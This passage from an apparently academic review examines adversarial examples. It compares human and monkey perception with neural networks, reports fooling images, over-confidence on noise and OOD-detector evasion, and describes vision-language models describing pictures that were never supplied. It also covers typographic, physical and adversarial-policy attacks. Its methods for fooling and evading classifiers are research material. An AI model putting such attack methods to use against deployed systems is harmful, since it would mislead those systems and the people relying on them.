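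In the sessions with cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include all seven of the original researchers, later reported that the real perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) in what seems to be the same group of people. On the same pictures, the ten networks used to make the perturbations were wrong every time.

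The experiment also tested whether the perturbations could steer people towards a particular answer. People saw, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the label the attacker had targeted more often than chance. This is hard to explain by damage to the picture alone, and it fits the idea that perturbations carry some information about the label.

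The steering was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. If having something at stake protected people, we might expect the reverse order. But this is weak evidence either way, because a spider on a screen is no threat, and the perturbation raised the error rate less for spiders and snakes than for the other groups.

People made far fewer errors when they could look for longer. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test on 50 people with no time limit, and the error rate was 13.5% with the real perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They suggest that the larger perturbations may have covered parts of the animal that people needed to see, which could also explain some of the original effect.

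### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can tell how a network labels a strange picture. They recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments, using pictures from several published attacks. In one experiment, participants saw fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time. In another, participants chose from 48 labels, and 88% of them chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. Buckner cited the study when he asked whether people would use the networks' features if they could recognise them.

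The figure of 88% sounds impressive, but Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out how little agreement it required. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses blindly will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, plus half of those who matched it exactly once. The probability that a blindfolded person matches it exactly once is

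$$48 \times \frac{1}{48} \times \left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{47} \approx 37\%$$

and the probability of two or more matches is about 26%. The method would therefore count about 45% of blindfolded people as agreeing with the network.

Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people agreed with the network.

| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
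| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the network's answer | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, choose one of eight | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, guess the network's wrong answer | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73% | 50% |
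| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 60% | 50% |

People still did better than chance, so Dujmović and colleagues ran five new experiments to find out how. The network labelled one fooling image, which contained a bright orange curve, "volcano". With random alternatives, people could pick "volcano" because volcanoes have orange lava. The colour no longer helped when the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have an orange glow. Across ten pictures, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. The network had assigned more than 99% confidence to each of its labels, with 999 alternatives available.

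The results also depended on which pictures were used. Some fooling images look like the thing in the label, such as a chain-link fence. But when Dujmović and colleagues made their own static-like images to fool two networks, people matched the networks' labels no more often than chance. The team also tested fooling images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way, and people still rarely chose that label when the other options were plausible too.

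Even complete agreement on this task would not show that the pictures fool people. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that their participants also distinguished between what a picture looks like and what it is. A golden blob may look more like a bagel than a pinwheel, but a person who picks "bagel" hasn't mistaken it for a bagel. A classifier can't express that distinction because it must give one of its labels.

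### Small changes and no time limit

The perturbations that made adversarial examples famous are much harder to see than the ones in these experiments. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore tested changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255 and let people look for as long as they liked. The change to the panda was smaller still, at less than one step.

In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. An attack had altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which copy looked more like a cat in some blocks of the test, and which looked more like a truck in others. If they simply preferred the sharper or less damaged copy, they would tend to choose it for both questions.

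With changes of two steps, people chose the copy that the attack predicted on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the network's preference was about 18 times as strong as people's. The human effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. Two similar experiments, each with about 390 people, also found a small preference in the predicted direction.

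These results support the view that perturbations contain patterns that both people and networks respond to. They also count against the idea that people resist the attacks only because they can't detect the changes, since the changes affected their choices. But the same people would still have called the picture an omelette. When the team asked people to classify single pictures, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

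So people seem to receive some of the misleading information but give it very little weight. An understanding of objects could explain this, because a person who sees an omelette has no reason to change their mind because of faint specks. Human vision may also weigh shapes more heavily than faint textures, without drawing on what the person knows. There is some evidence for this second explanation, since people tended to be influenced more by perturbations made with networks that relied more on shape, and those perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

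### Small changes that alter what people see

Perturbations can affect people much more if the attacker designs them using networks that have undergone adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs to change such networks' answers. They then showed 119 people the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and had them choose from nine labels, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab".

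With a perturbation of L2 size 30, people chose a label other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular label, they chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result does not depend on a very brief glimpse.

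Gaziv and colleagues call an L2 change of 30 small because random noise of that size does not alter people's answers, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But it is roughly 20 times the L2 size of the change to the panda. Pasting a piece of one photograph into another produces an L2 change of roughly 130 times the square root of the share of the picture it covers. A change of 30 is therefore enough to replace about 5% of the picture, or a square of 52 by 52 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224, which is large enough to show a small dog.

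The networks did more than paste in pieces of another animal, since they could turn an animal's existing outline into part of a different one. Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending in photographs from the target class, which had no effect within the same limit. But the altered pictures may not have fooled anyone. Elsayed and colleagues could say that people had made a mistake, because the same people would generally give a different answer with more time. If an altered picture of a bird looks like a dog to most people, however long they look, it is hard to say what they have got wrong, just as it is when people see a dog in a drawing.

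The experiment is better evidence about the distance between categories than about people making mistakes. It shows that many photographs have pictures nearby that people would put in another category, as the geometric explanations predict. The size of the change needed may vary. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a robust model that changed each value by at most 8 steps out of 255, yet fairly often seemed to change what people would see as well. This is the researchers' own impression, which they did not test on other people.

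People also disagree about some pictures. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated digits that networks were uncertain about or classified differently, collected answers from 400 people, and kept those of 246. It used the results to build a collection of digits that people read differently. Such digits have no agreed answer, so nobody can call one of the readings an adversarial error.

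A network that resists attacks may still see differently from people in other ways. In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, a perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as it affected a comparable robust network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which also involved online tests with people, makes the general point in its title.

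### Neurons in a monkey's brain

To look for adversarial effects inside the brain, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the part of the brain that recognises objects. They built a network to predict how each site would respond to a picture, used it to find small changes that should alter the response, and showed the monkey the altered pictures. They then retrained the network on the results and repeated the process over six days.

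The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the end of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than the same kind of units in two adversarially trained networks. Even changes of L2 size 1, smaller than turning one colour pixel from black to white, affected them. When 50 people judged whether a picture with such a change was identical to the original, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

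One site responded most strongly to pictures of pressure gauges. Changing a picture of a dog by an L2 size of 2.5 made the site respond just as strongly to it. Larger changes raised the sites' average response to 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the normal pictures they responded to most strongly.

Guo and colleagues saw a paradox in this, because monkeys' vision seems robust while the neurons it depends on do not. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox if the brain recognises objects from the activity of many neurons together. A picture altered to change one neuron's response may then have no effect on what the monkey recognises. They assumed that the altered pictures did not fool the monkey, but the experiment did not test this.

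Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, went on to control small groups of sites in three monkeys. They used nearly imperceptible image changes to raise the activity of chosen sites while mostly leaving neighbouring sites unaffected. One site had produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second on ordinary pictures, but averaged 514 on altered ones. The team also produced a recognisable MIT logo in the recorded responses by giving each column of the logo its own pattern of activity.

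This weakens the reply from Lonnqvist and colleagues a little, since the attacker can now influence several voters at once. But the groups contained only about ten sites, and the experiments measured neural activity, not what the monkeys thought the pictures showed. Yuan and colleagues did test the choices of monkeys and people in 2020, and the perturbations shifted both in the intended direction, but they were large enough for people to see clearly.

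A monkey has needs and knows a good deal about solid objects, yet neurons late in its visual system react strongly to tiny changes in an image. Having needs therefore does not seem to remove the kind of sensitivity that the mathematical explanations describe. If needs or understanding protect the monkey, they probably affect how its brain combines or checks the signals from these neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may have an error-correcting mechanism of this sort, but they don't know what it is.

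### Tests on unequal terms

Comparisons between people and machines are seldom fair. Researchers can't calculate gradients through a brain, so they have to attack people with changes designed to fool something else. When Guo and colleagues improved their model of the monkey's neurons over several days, the effect of the smallest perturbations increased 2.7-fold. The increase presumably came from the researchers' better knowledge of the neurons, not from a change in the neurons' sensitivity.

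Elsayed and colleagues therefore left open two explanations for why people do better with more time. One is that people are more robust than the tested networks, perhaps because the brain has many feedback connections that those networks lacked, which take time to work. The other is that people remain highly vulnerable, but changes designed for networks without feedback don't transfer to a brain that is using it. Testing people with changes designed for networks cannot rule out the second explanation.

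A fairer comparison is between people and a network that, like them, was not used to make the perturbations. The figures of 52% and 85.3% are informative because they come from such a comparison. It is still not perfect, because that network had more in common with the ones the attacker used than any person did.

The usual rules also favour people, because researchers choose ε so that people will not change their answer. A test of smell would favour dogs in the same way if it allowed only changes too slight for dogs to notice, some of which might still confuse a machine.

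In defence of networks, Zhou and Firestone point out that people have a further advantage, because some changes never reach their eyes. The original change to the panda was too small to alter the picture on an ordinary screen, so people looking at the screen could resist it without having needs or understanding anything. Dujmović and colleagues answer that poor eyesight cannot be the main difference, because networks also make mistakes after changes that people can easily see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose. This is a good reason to think that networks and people use different features, but it applies to those visible changes and not to the panda.

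### Gulls, eggs and orchids

Natural selection can produce deceptive inputs without anyone calculating a gradient. Bee orchids of the genus *Ophrys* have flowers that look and feel somewhat like a female bee and, more importantly, smell like one. A male lands on the flower, tries to mate with it and flies off carrying pollen. Orchids whose scent attracted more males left more offspring, so over many generations the scent came closer to what males respond to. An attacker who can't see inside a model does something similar by trying many inputs and keeping those that work.

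Other animals prefer an exaggerated fake to the real thing. A herring gull chick gets food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher, a wading bird, may try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

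The linear explanation of adversarial examples fits these cases quite well. If the chick's response keeps rising with redness, contrast and thinness, an object with more of each than any real bill will get a stronger response. Similarly, an attacker can give a picture of a panda a stronger "gibbon" pattern than real gibbons have.

These animals count against the bold prediction that having something at stake protects a creature. The chick will die without food, and it pecks at the rod because it is hungry. An enactivist could reply that chicks never meet striped rods in nature, so evolution had no chance to select against the mistake. But the same defense could be made for a network, since ordinary training never shows it a perturbed panda. The reply also doesn't cover male bees, which do meet orchids in nature.

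An animal's needs may even make it better off being easy to fool. A male bee that investigates every promising scent wastes some time on flowers, but one that is too careful may never find a mate. Since a wasted visit harms the bee less than a missed mate, it may do best by risking many wasted visits.

The comparison with adversarial examples has limits. Nobody would confuse a striped rod with a gull, and the chick may see the difference too and peck anyway. The rod is therefore closer to a fooling image than to the altered panda, which looks almost the same to people as the original. The orchid fools the bee by resembling the real thing in the ways that matter to the bee. The panda may fool the network similarly, if the perturbation gives it the patterns that the network uses to recognise gibbons.

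Animals can also correct their mistakes. A male bee fooled by an orchid eventually leaves, and can learn to avoid that flower's scent. In the 1960s, Jack Hailman found that newly hatched laughing gulls pecked at very crude models, but after about a week in the nest they preferred accurate ones. GoogLeNet would give the same wrong answer to the altered panda every time it processed the picture.

This supports the more cautious prediction, that creatures with needs discover and correct only some of their mistakes. A reed warbler may feed a cuckoo chick for weeks without discovering that it isn't her own, although the cuckoo has destroyed her brood. The gull chick, by contrast, gets food within seconds of pecking at the right thing. Its improvement could come from this quick feedback, from its need for food, or from both. To find out, we would need to compare two learners that get the same feedback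 when only one of them has anything to lose.

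## Second dispute: can a network tell that an input is meaningless?

A person shown television static says that it is static. An ImageNet classifier has no label for static, so it has to output the name of some object, and it may do so with more than 99% confidence. Critics who think that images mean nothing to networks may see this as better evidence than the altered panda, a photograph of one animal that the network classified as another. Static shows nothing, so they would expect a system with any sense of what it was looking at to notice.

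An engineer might reply that the network's designers gave it no way to reject an input. If that is the whole problem, adding a reject option should solve it, even in a network that has no needs and understands nothing.

### Fooling images and one-word questions

Nguyen and colleagues made most of their fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm. A program changed an image at random and ran a network on the result. If the new image scored higher for some label than any earlier image had, the program kept it as the best for that label. One version of the program changed pixels independently and produced images like static. The other changed formulas that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tended to produce symmetry and repetition.

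On MNIST, fewer than 50 generations of breeding produced unrecognisable images that a network labelled as each digit with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the static-like images had a median confidence of only about 22% even after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 labels reached at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, close to the same network's median of 87% on photographs it labelled correctly and far above its 34% on those it got wrong.

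The patterns contained features of the objects they were labelled as. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. To be labelled a baseball, an image only needed the features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 labels. Many images also repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly, whereas a person would be less sure that a picture showed a fox if it had five pairs of fox ears.

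Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an MNIST network without breeding images. They gave it 10,000 inputs of random noise, and it assigned more than half of its confidence to a single digit for 98.35% of them. It called 45.3% of these a 5 and none an 8. However, the noise included pixel values outside the range 0 to 1, so no screen could have displayed the inputs unaltered.

Zhang, Chen and Qian (2023), in *Fooling Examples*, started from noise or from a plain white or black image and took repeated gradient steps towards a chosen label, keeping each pixel value within 32 of its starting value on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Nearly every attempt fooled the network they had used to calculate the changes. They then sent images made with four networks to Google's commercial image-labelling service. It returned something close to the intended label for 63.4% of the images that began as plain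 black, but for only 0.2% of those that began as noise with every value equally likely. The service could return up to ten labels, which made a match easier. A change of 32 is also easy to see on a plain background, so some of the black images may have contained a faint likeness of the object.

Networks that read text can fail in a similar way. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) took questions that networks had answered and repeatedly removed the word that least affected the network's prediction, as long as the answer stayed the same. They gave one network a passage about how Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. It answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with 78% confidence, and it gave the same answer with 91% confidence when the question was reduced to the single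 word "did".

Across three tasks, the shortened texts averaged about two words. When people saw only the shortened versions, their score on the reading task fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76% to 41%.

"Did" isn't quite like static, because the network still had the passage and could guess what someone would ask about it. The network's confidence is harder to defend in another example. The passage said where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised, and the question was about the Broncos. Without the word "Broncos", nobody could have known which team the question meant, but the network's confidence stayed at about 90%. Feng and colleagues searched for shortened questions that kept the answer, so their results don't show that a randomly chosen word would also get a confident answer.

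### Why confidence grows with distance

Softmax is part of the cause, because it always divides 100% among the known labels. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a network with ten separate outputs, each of which could stay near zero. It confidently mislabelled 68% of noise inputs, compared with 98% for the softmax network, so the forced division isn't the whole explanation. It also doesn't explain why one digit scored far above the rest, since softmax could have given every digit 10%.

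Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this typically happens to ReLU networks, the common kind that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. Now multiply every number in an input *x* by a steadily growing factor α. Since the number of regions is finite and none of them is bent, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for label *k* is

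$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where the weights *v* and the constant *a* no longer change. As α grows, so do the gaps between the largest logit and the others, and softmax turns large gaps into near certainty.

Suppose the logits for some input are 2, 1 and 0, and the constants are zero. The first label gets a probability of 67%. If we multiply the input by ten, the logits become 20, 10 and 0, and the first label's probability rises to over 99.99%, even though the input is now further from anything in the training data.

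The proof covers almost every direction in which an input can move away, as long as no two labels have identical weights in a region. But it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values stop at 1. To test whether the problem also occurs within that limit, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then cut the values back to the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of these images, so the problem affects images with valid pixel values even though the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

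A radial basis function (RBF) network does the opposite, because it responds strongly only to inputs near its stored points. Hein and colleagues proved that it assigns almost equal confidence to every label far from the data, and the one that Goodfellow and colleagues tested made no confident mistakes on noise. An RBF network has no more needs or understanding than any other classifier, so confidence on noise is a poor sign that images mean nothing to a network. However, RBF networks also respond weakly to ordinary pictures that differ much from the stored points.

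### Teaching a classifier to decline

The simplest repair is a reject option, which makes the system refuse to answer when its confidence is below some threshold, such as 90%. This helps when the network is unsure, but an input with logits of 20, 10 and 0 passes with more than 99.99% confidence. Some engineers divide all the logits by a fixed number before applying softmax. Dividing by ten would lower the confidence for that input to 67%, but an input ten times further out would still get more than 99.99%.

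Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a label for fooling images and retraining the networks with examples of them. This worked fairly well on ImageNet, where median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after the team added 9,000 of them to the training set. It failed on MNIST. The team trained a series of 15 networks, adding fresh fooling images to the training set each time, but the breeding program still produced images that the last network classified with a median confidence of 99%.

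Even on ImageNet, the retrained network seems to have learned to recognise a style of picture, whether or not the picture showed anything. The researchers tested it on 70 images that people had bred with the same kind of formulas, choosing ones that looked like recognisable things. The network put 45 of them in the class for fooling images.

Another idea was to use generative models, which learn how probable a picture is as well as which label fits it. A system could then discount its answer when a picture is improbable. Nguyen and colleagues thought such models might be harder to fool, but the models of 2014 could not handle ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one on adversarial digits, and it misclassified 97.5% of them. Hein and colleagues cite later reports that generative models can assign high probability to pictures quite unlike their training data.

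Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over all labels on noise images. Half of the training images were ordinary and half were noise. In a stronger version, which borrows from adversarial training, they altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible before training on it. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 10% is the lowest possible value.

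| Pictures shown | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial photographs | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

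None of this reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Training on plain noise completely solved the problem of plain noise, but an attacker could undo the repair by changing the noise slightly. Training on altered noise also stopped that attack, even though the attack took 200 steps in the test and only 40 in training. Both methods also made the network much less confident about house numbers, for which it had no label, but they made little difference with the CIFAR-100 photographs. Hein and colleagues found it harder to lower a network's confidence when the unfamiliar pictures were more like the ones it was trained on.

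An out-of-distribution detector is meant to separate inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes how such a detector can compare the network's confidence with a threshold. One way to measure how well this works is to repeatedly pick a random photograph that resembles the training data and a random input that doesn't, then count how often the network is more confident about the photograph. Random guessing would give 50%.

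With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the figure was 83% for random noise. It dropped to 3.5% after an attacker altered the noise, so the detector nearly always scored the attacker's noise higher than real photographs. Training on altered noise raised this to 99.9%, but the figure for adversarial photographs was only 51%. Detectors built specifically to catch adversarial photographs haven't proved reliable either, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten of them.

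Feng and colleagues had more modest success with text. They trained their networks further to have low confidence in their answers to the shortened questions. After this training, they could cut questions on the reading task only to an average of 5 words, compared with 2.3 before. The question about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and the network's confidence in its answer was 52%.

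Some of these repairs worked well against the inputs they were designed for, even though the networks still had nothing at stake. The protection was patchy. Enactivists would expect gaps when an engineer supplies the protection, but the gaps could have other causes.

### Models that can say a picture is blank

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and produce sentences, so their output can include "the picture is blank" or "I can't answer." Having to choose from a fixed list of labels therefore can't explain their failures.

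Some networks do detect noise. In one example from *Know What You do not Know* (2025), GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, first identified an ear tag correctly. As the researchers added noise, its answers became confused, and it finally declined to answer, describing the picture as mostly multicoloured noise. In another example, a version of Claude recognised a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence. As the picture became more blurred, its answers became vaguer, until it identified only a lake, with 60% confidence. The paper counts this last answer as a failure to refuse, though a person looking at a very blurred photograph might reasonably give the same answer.

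*Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave models an explicit "unknown" option and measured how often they chose it.

| Model | Normal picture | No picture | Picture degraded with black | Picture degraded with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 3% | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 1% | 0% | 5% | 81% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
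| LLaVA, 7 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the models usually chose "unknown" for noise, so some current networks pass a test similar to the static test. But the same two never chose "unknown" when there was no picture. In another test, the researchers asked six models whether a picture contained an object that wasn't in it, and the models answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking them about pictures that were never supplied. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions researchers often use in tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed diseases from scans that did not exist, and skin cancer and heart attacks were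 among its most common diagnoses. The newest version of a model sometimes did worse than older ones.

Four of the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests without seeing any pictures. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no picture and asked it to guess. So accuracy doesn't show whether a model is using a picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a single answer doesn't show this either, and compares each answer with the one the model gives when the picture is missing. Confidence is also unreliable. In the cases that *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents, three models gave wrong answers about plainly visible things with more than 99% confidence, and the answers stayed the same after the researchers removed the relevant part of the picture.

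Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the loss that engineers use in training. They compare the best possible model with the best model that never looks at the picture, and show that the difference in their average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the amount of information the picture *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. Suppose the answer to "What colour is the banana?" is yellow nine times out of ten and green otherwise. A model that ignores the picture and always gives yellow a probability of 90% has an average loss of about 0.33. Giving each colour 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that always saw the colour would have a loss of zero. So the model gets about halfway from an even guess to zero loss without using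 the picture. Training also never pairs a question with a blank or unrelated picture, so the model is never penalised for inventing an answer when it is shown one.

The researchers then gave the models the practice they had lacked. They first trained the models to match questions with the right pictures. Next, they showed each question with its proper picture, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The models had to answer when the picture was the proper one and decline otherwise. Across 15 versions of ten models, the share of invented answers on invalid pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. None of the remaining invented answers were about blank pictures, and most involved wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

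The repair makes the model decline some valid questions. Across four training runs of one model with the same recipe, the share wrongly declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%. But the improvement came from practice with the wrong pictures, not from general training in refusing.

Some models may already have the information they need to decline to answer, but rarely use it without help. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of videos of simple physical events. In one video of each pair, a single change, such as hiding part of the scene, makes the outcome impossible to determine. The best of 16 models scored only 0.292 on answering when the outcome was knowable and abstaining when it wasn't. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds of video apart, with a score of up to 0.91 where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers could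 also make a model abstain more or less often by shifting that activity in one direction or the other.

### What a refusal shows

A model can refuse to answer for reasons unrelated to the picture. *VisionTrap* (2025) asked models unanswerable questions about surreal images. PaliGemma, a Google model, answered most of them with "Sorry, as a base VLM I am not trained to answer this question." Nothing in that sentence depends on what the picture shows. Some other models gave more specific reasons, such as that goldfish don't have dreams anyone could decode.

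The refusals that Ahmed and colleagues trained depend on the picture, since the same question gets an answer with one picture and a refusal with another. This answers the complaint about behaviour, which began with static, at least for blank pictures. It also partly answers the complaint about understanding. The researchers at the Santa Fe workshop listed knowing when one needs more information among the things that go along with understanding. A model that declines because the right X-ray is missing does a little of this, though it may still not know what a lung is.

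The model can recognise that a picture is meaningless if "meaningless" means only that the picture doesn't show what the question is about. A trained refusal can have content in the same way as the fault light on a smoke alarm, which is about the sensor and is wrong if it comes on when the sensor is working. Training kept the answer "the image is blank" because it matched blank images, so on the teleosemantic view the answer is about blankness, and it is mistaken when the model gives it for a valid picture.

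Whether a picture is senseless in the sense of lacking significance, by contrast, depends on what someone wants from it. Television static annoys a viewer who wants to watch a match, but it may be just what an engineer testing the aerial is looking for. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of their fooling images in a university art competition, where they won an award. A vision-language model that declines to answer presumably wants nothing from the picture.

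An enactivist can therefore accept every result about refusals and still deny that the model finds static meaningless. But she would have to deny this even of a model that always refused correctly, so she can't use a classifier's confidence that static is a lion as evidence that nothing matters to the classifier.

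## Third dispute: does grounding make a system harder to fool?

If missing meaning makes networks easy to fool, giving them more of what critics say they lack should make them harder to fool. Depending on the critic, that could be language, a body that can move and look again, or something to gain and lose. Researchers who favour the mathematical explanations expect more from measures that don't add meaning, such as training against attacks. Engineers have tried both kinds of remedy, but mostly for practical reasons and seldom in ways that are easy to compare.

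### Pictures with captions

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from about 400 million pictures and the text that appeared with them on the internet. It has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. Training adjusted both until a picture's list was close to the list for its own caption and far from the lists for other captions. To classify a photograph, someone writes a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of an apple", and CLIP picks the phrase whose list is closest to the photograph's. Its labels are therefore connected to the rest of language, unlike GoogLeNet's label "panda".

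Researchers at OpenAI then stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A person can read the note too, but still sees an apple. CLIP could make this mistake only because it had learned to associate the written word with iPods, so training on text had made a new kind of error possible.

Training with text hasn't removed the weakness to small perturbations either. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes an attempt to protect CLIP and LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to process pictures. The researchers first trained CLIP's text network on ordinary data, then kept it fixed while they trained the picture network on perturbed images from a huge set of captioned pictures. They continued this adversarial training while teaching LLaVA to follow instructions about pictures, letting the perturbations change each pixel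 value by up to 4 steps out of 255 in one version and 8 in another. They would hardly have needed adversarial training if captions had already made the models robust.

A critic could reply that captions might still help a little, but this is hard to check because models trained with and without text usually differ in many other ways. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes results for random changes to colour, contrast and brightness that no attacker has chosen. The average scores of four models trained with text ranged from 6.5 to 10.4, and those of five trained without it from 5.0 to 10.7. Three of the models trained with text were versions of CLIP with nearly the same design, but their scores ranged from 6.5 to 10.3 depending on which collection of pictures they were trained on. Any effect of text in these figures is too small to separate from the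 effect of the pictures.

Fang and colleagues separated the two in 2022 for another kind of robustness, the ability to recognise familiar objects in unfamiliar styles and settings. CLIP is much better at this than older networks. They separately varied the number of pictures, the variety of pictures, the use of captions and the loss. The variety of pictures explained most of CLIP's advantage, and the captions contributed little or nothing. They weren't studying attacks, but their result is a reason not to assume that language explains whatever CLIP does well.

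### Looking again

Enactivists would not expect captions to help much, because they think perceiving is something an agent does, and a network that reads captions still receives its input passively. Rafiee and Sutton give the example of moving one's head to resolve an ambiguity in a scene. They also cite work from around 1990 in which Ballard and Whitehead treated vision as moving the eyes or body to get the information a task requires.

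A system that moves has an advantage over GoogLeNet, but attackers can plan for movement. An attacker calculates a perturbation for particular pixels, and if the camera shifts slightly, the perturbation may no longer line up with them. However, Athalye and colleagues printed a toy turtle that a network classified as a rifle in about 82% of their photographs of it. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign fooled a classifier in most of the frames from a moving car, so a majority vote among the frames would still have produced the answer "45 mph".

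These experiments show that more views don't help much when they all contain the same misleading pattern. They are less informative about active perception, because nothing in the car chose where to look. A robot that checked its answer could pick up the turtle and detect that it was far too light for a rifle. But it would need some reason to check an answer that its network gives with high confidence.

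### Agents trained by reward

Reinforcement learning provides both action and feedback, because an agent acts and the rewards it receives gradually change its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) raised the possibility that some of these methods would produce agents that are harder to fool, since the agents gather their own training examples. The researchers tested agents trained with three methods on four Atari games. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues count this work among the studies showing that small perturbations to what such agents see can still fool them.

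Gleave and colleagues then tried an attack that changes no pixels. They used a simulated game between two humanoid robots, in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the runner for hundreds of millions of time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many steps.

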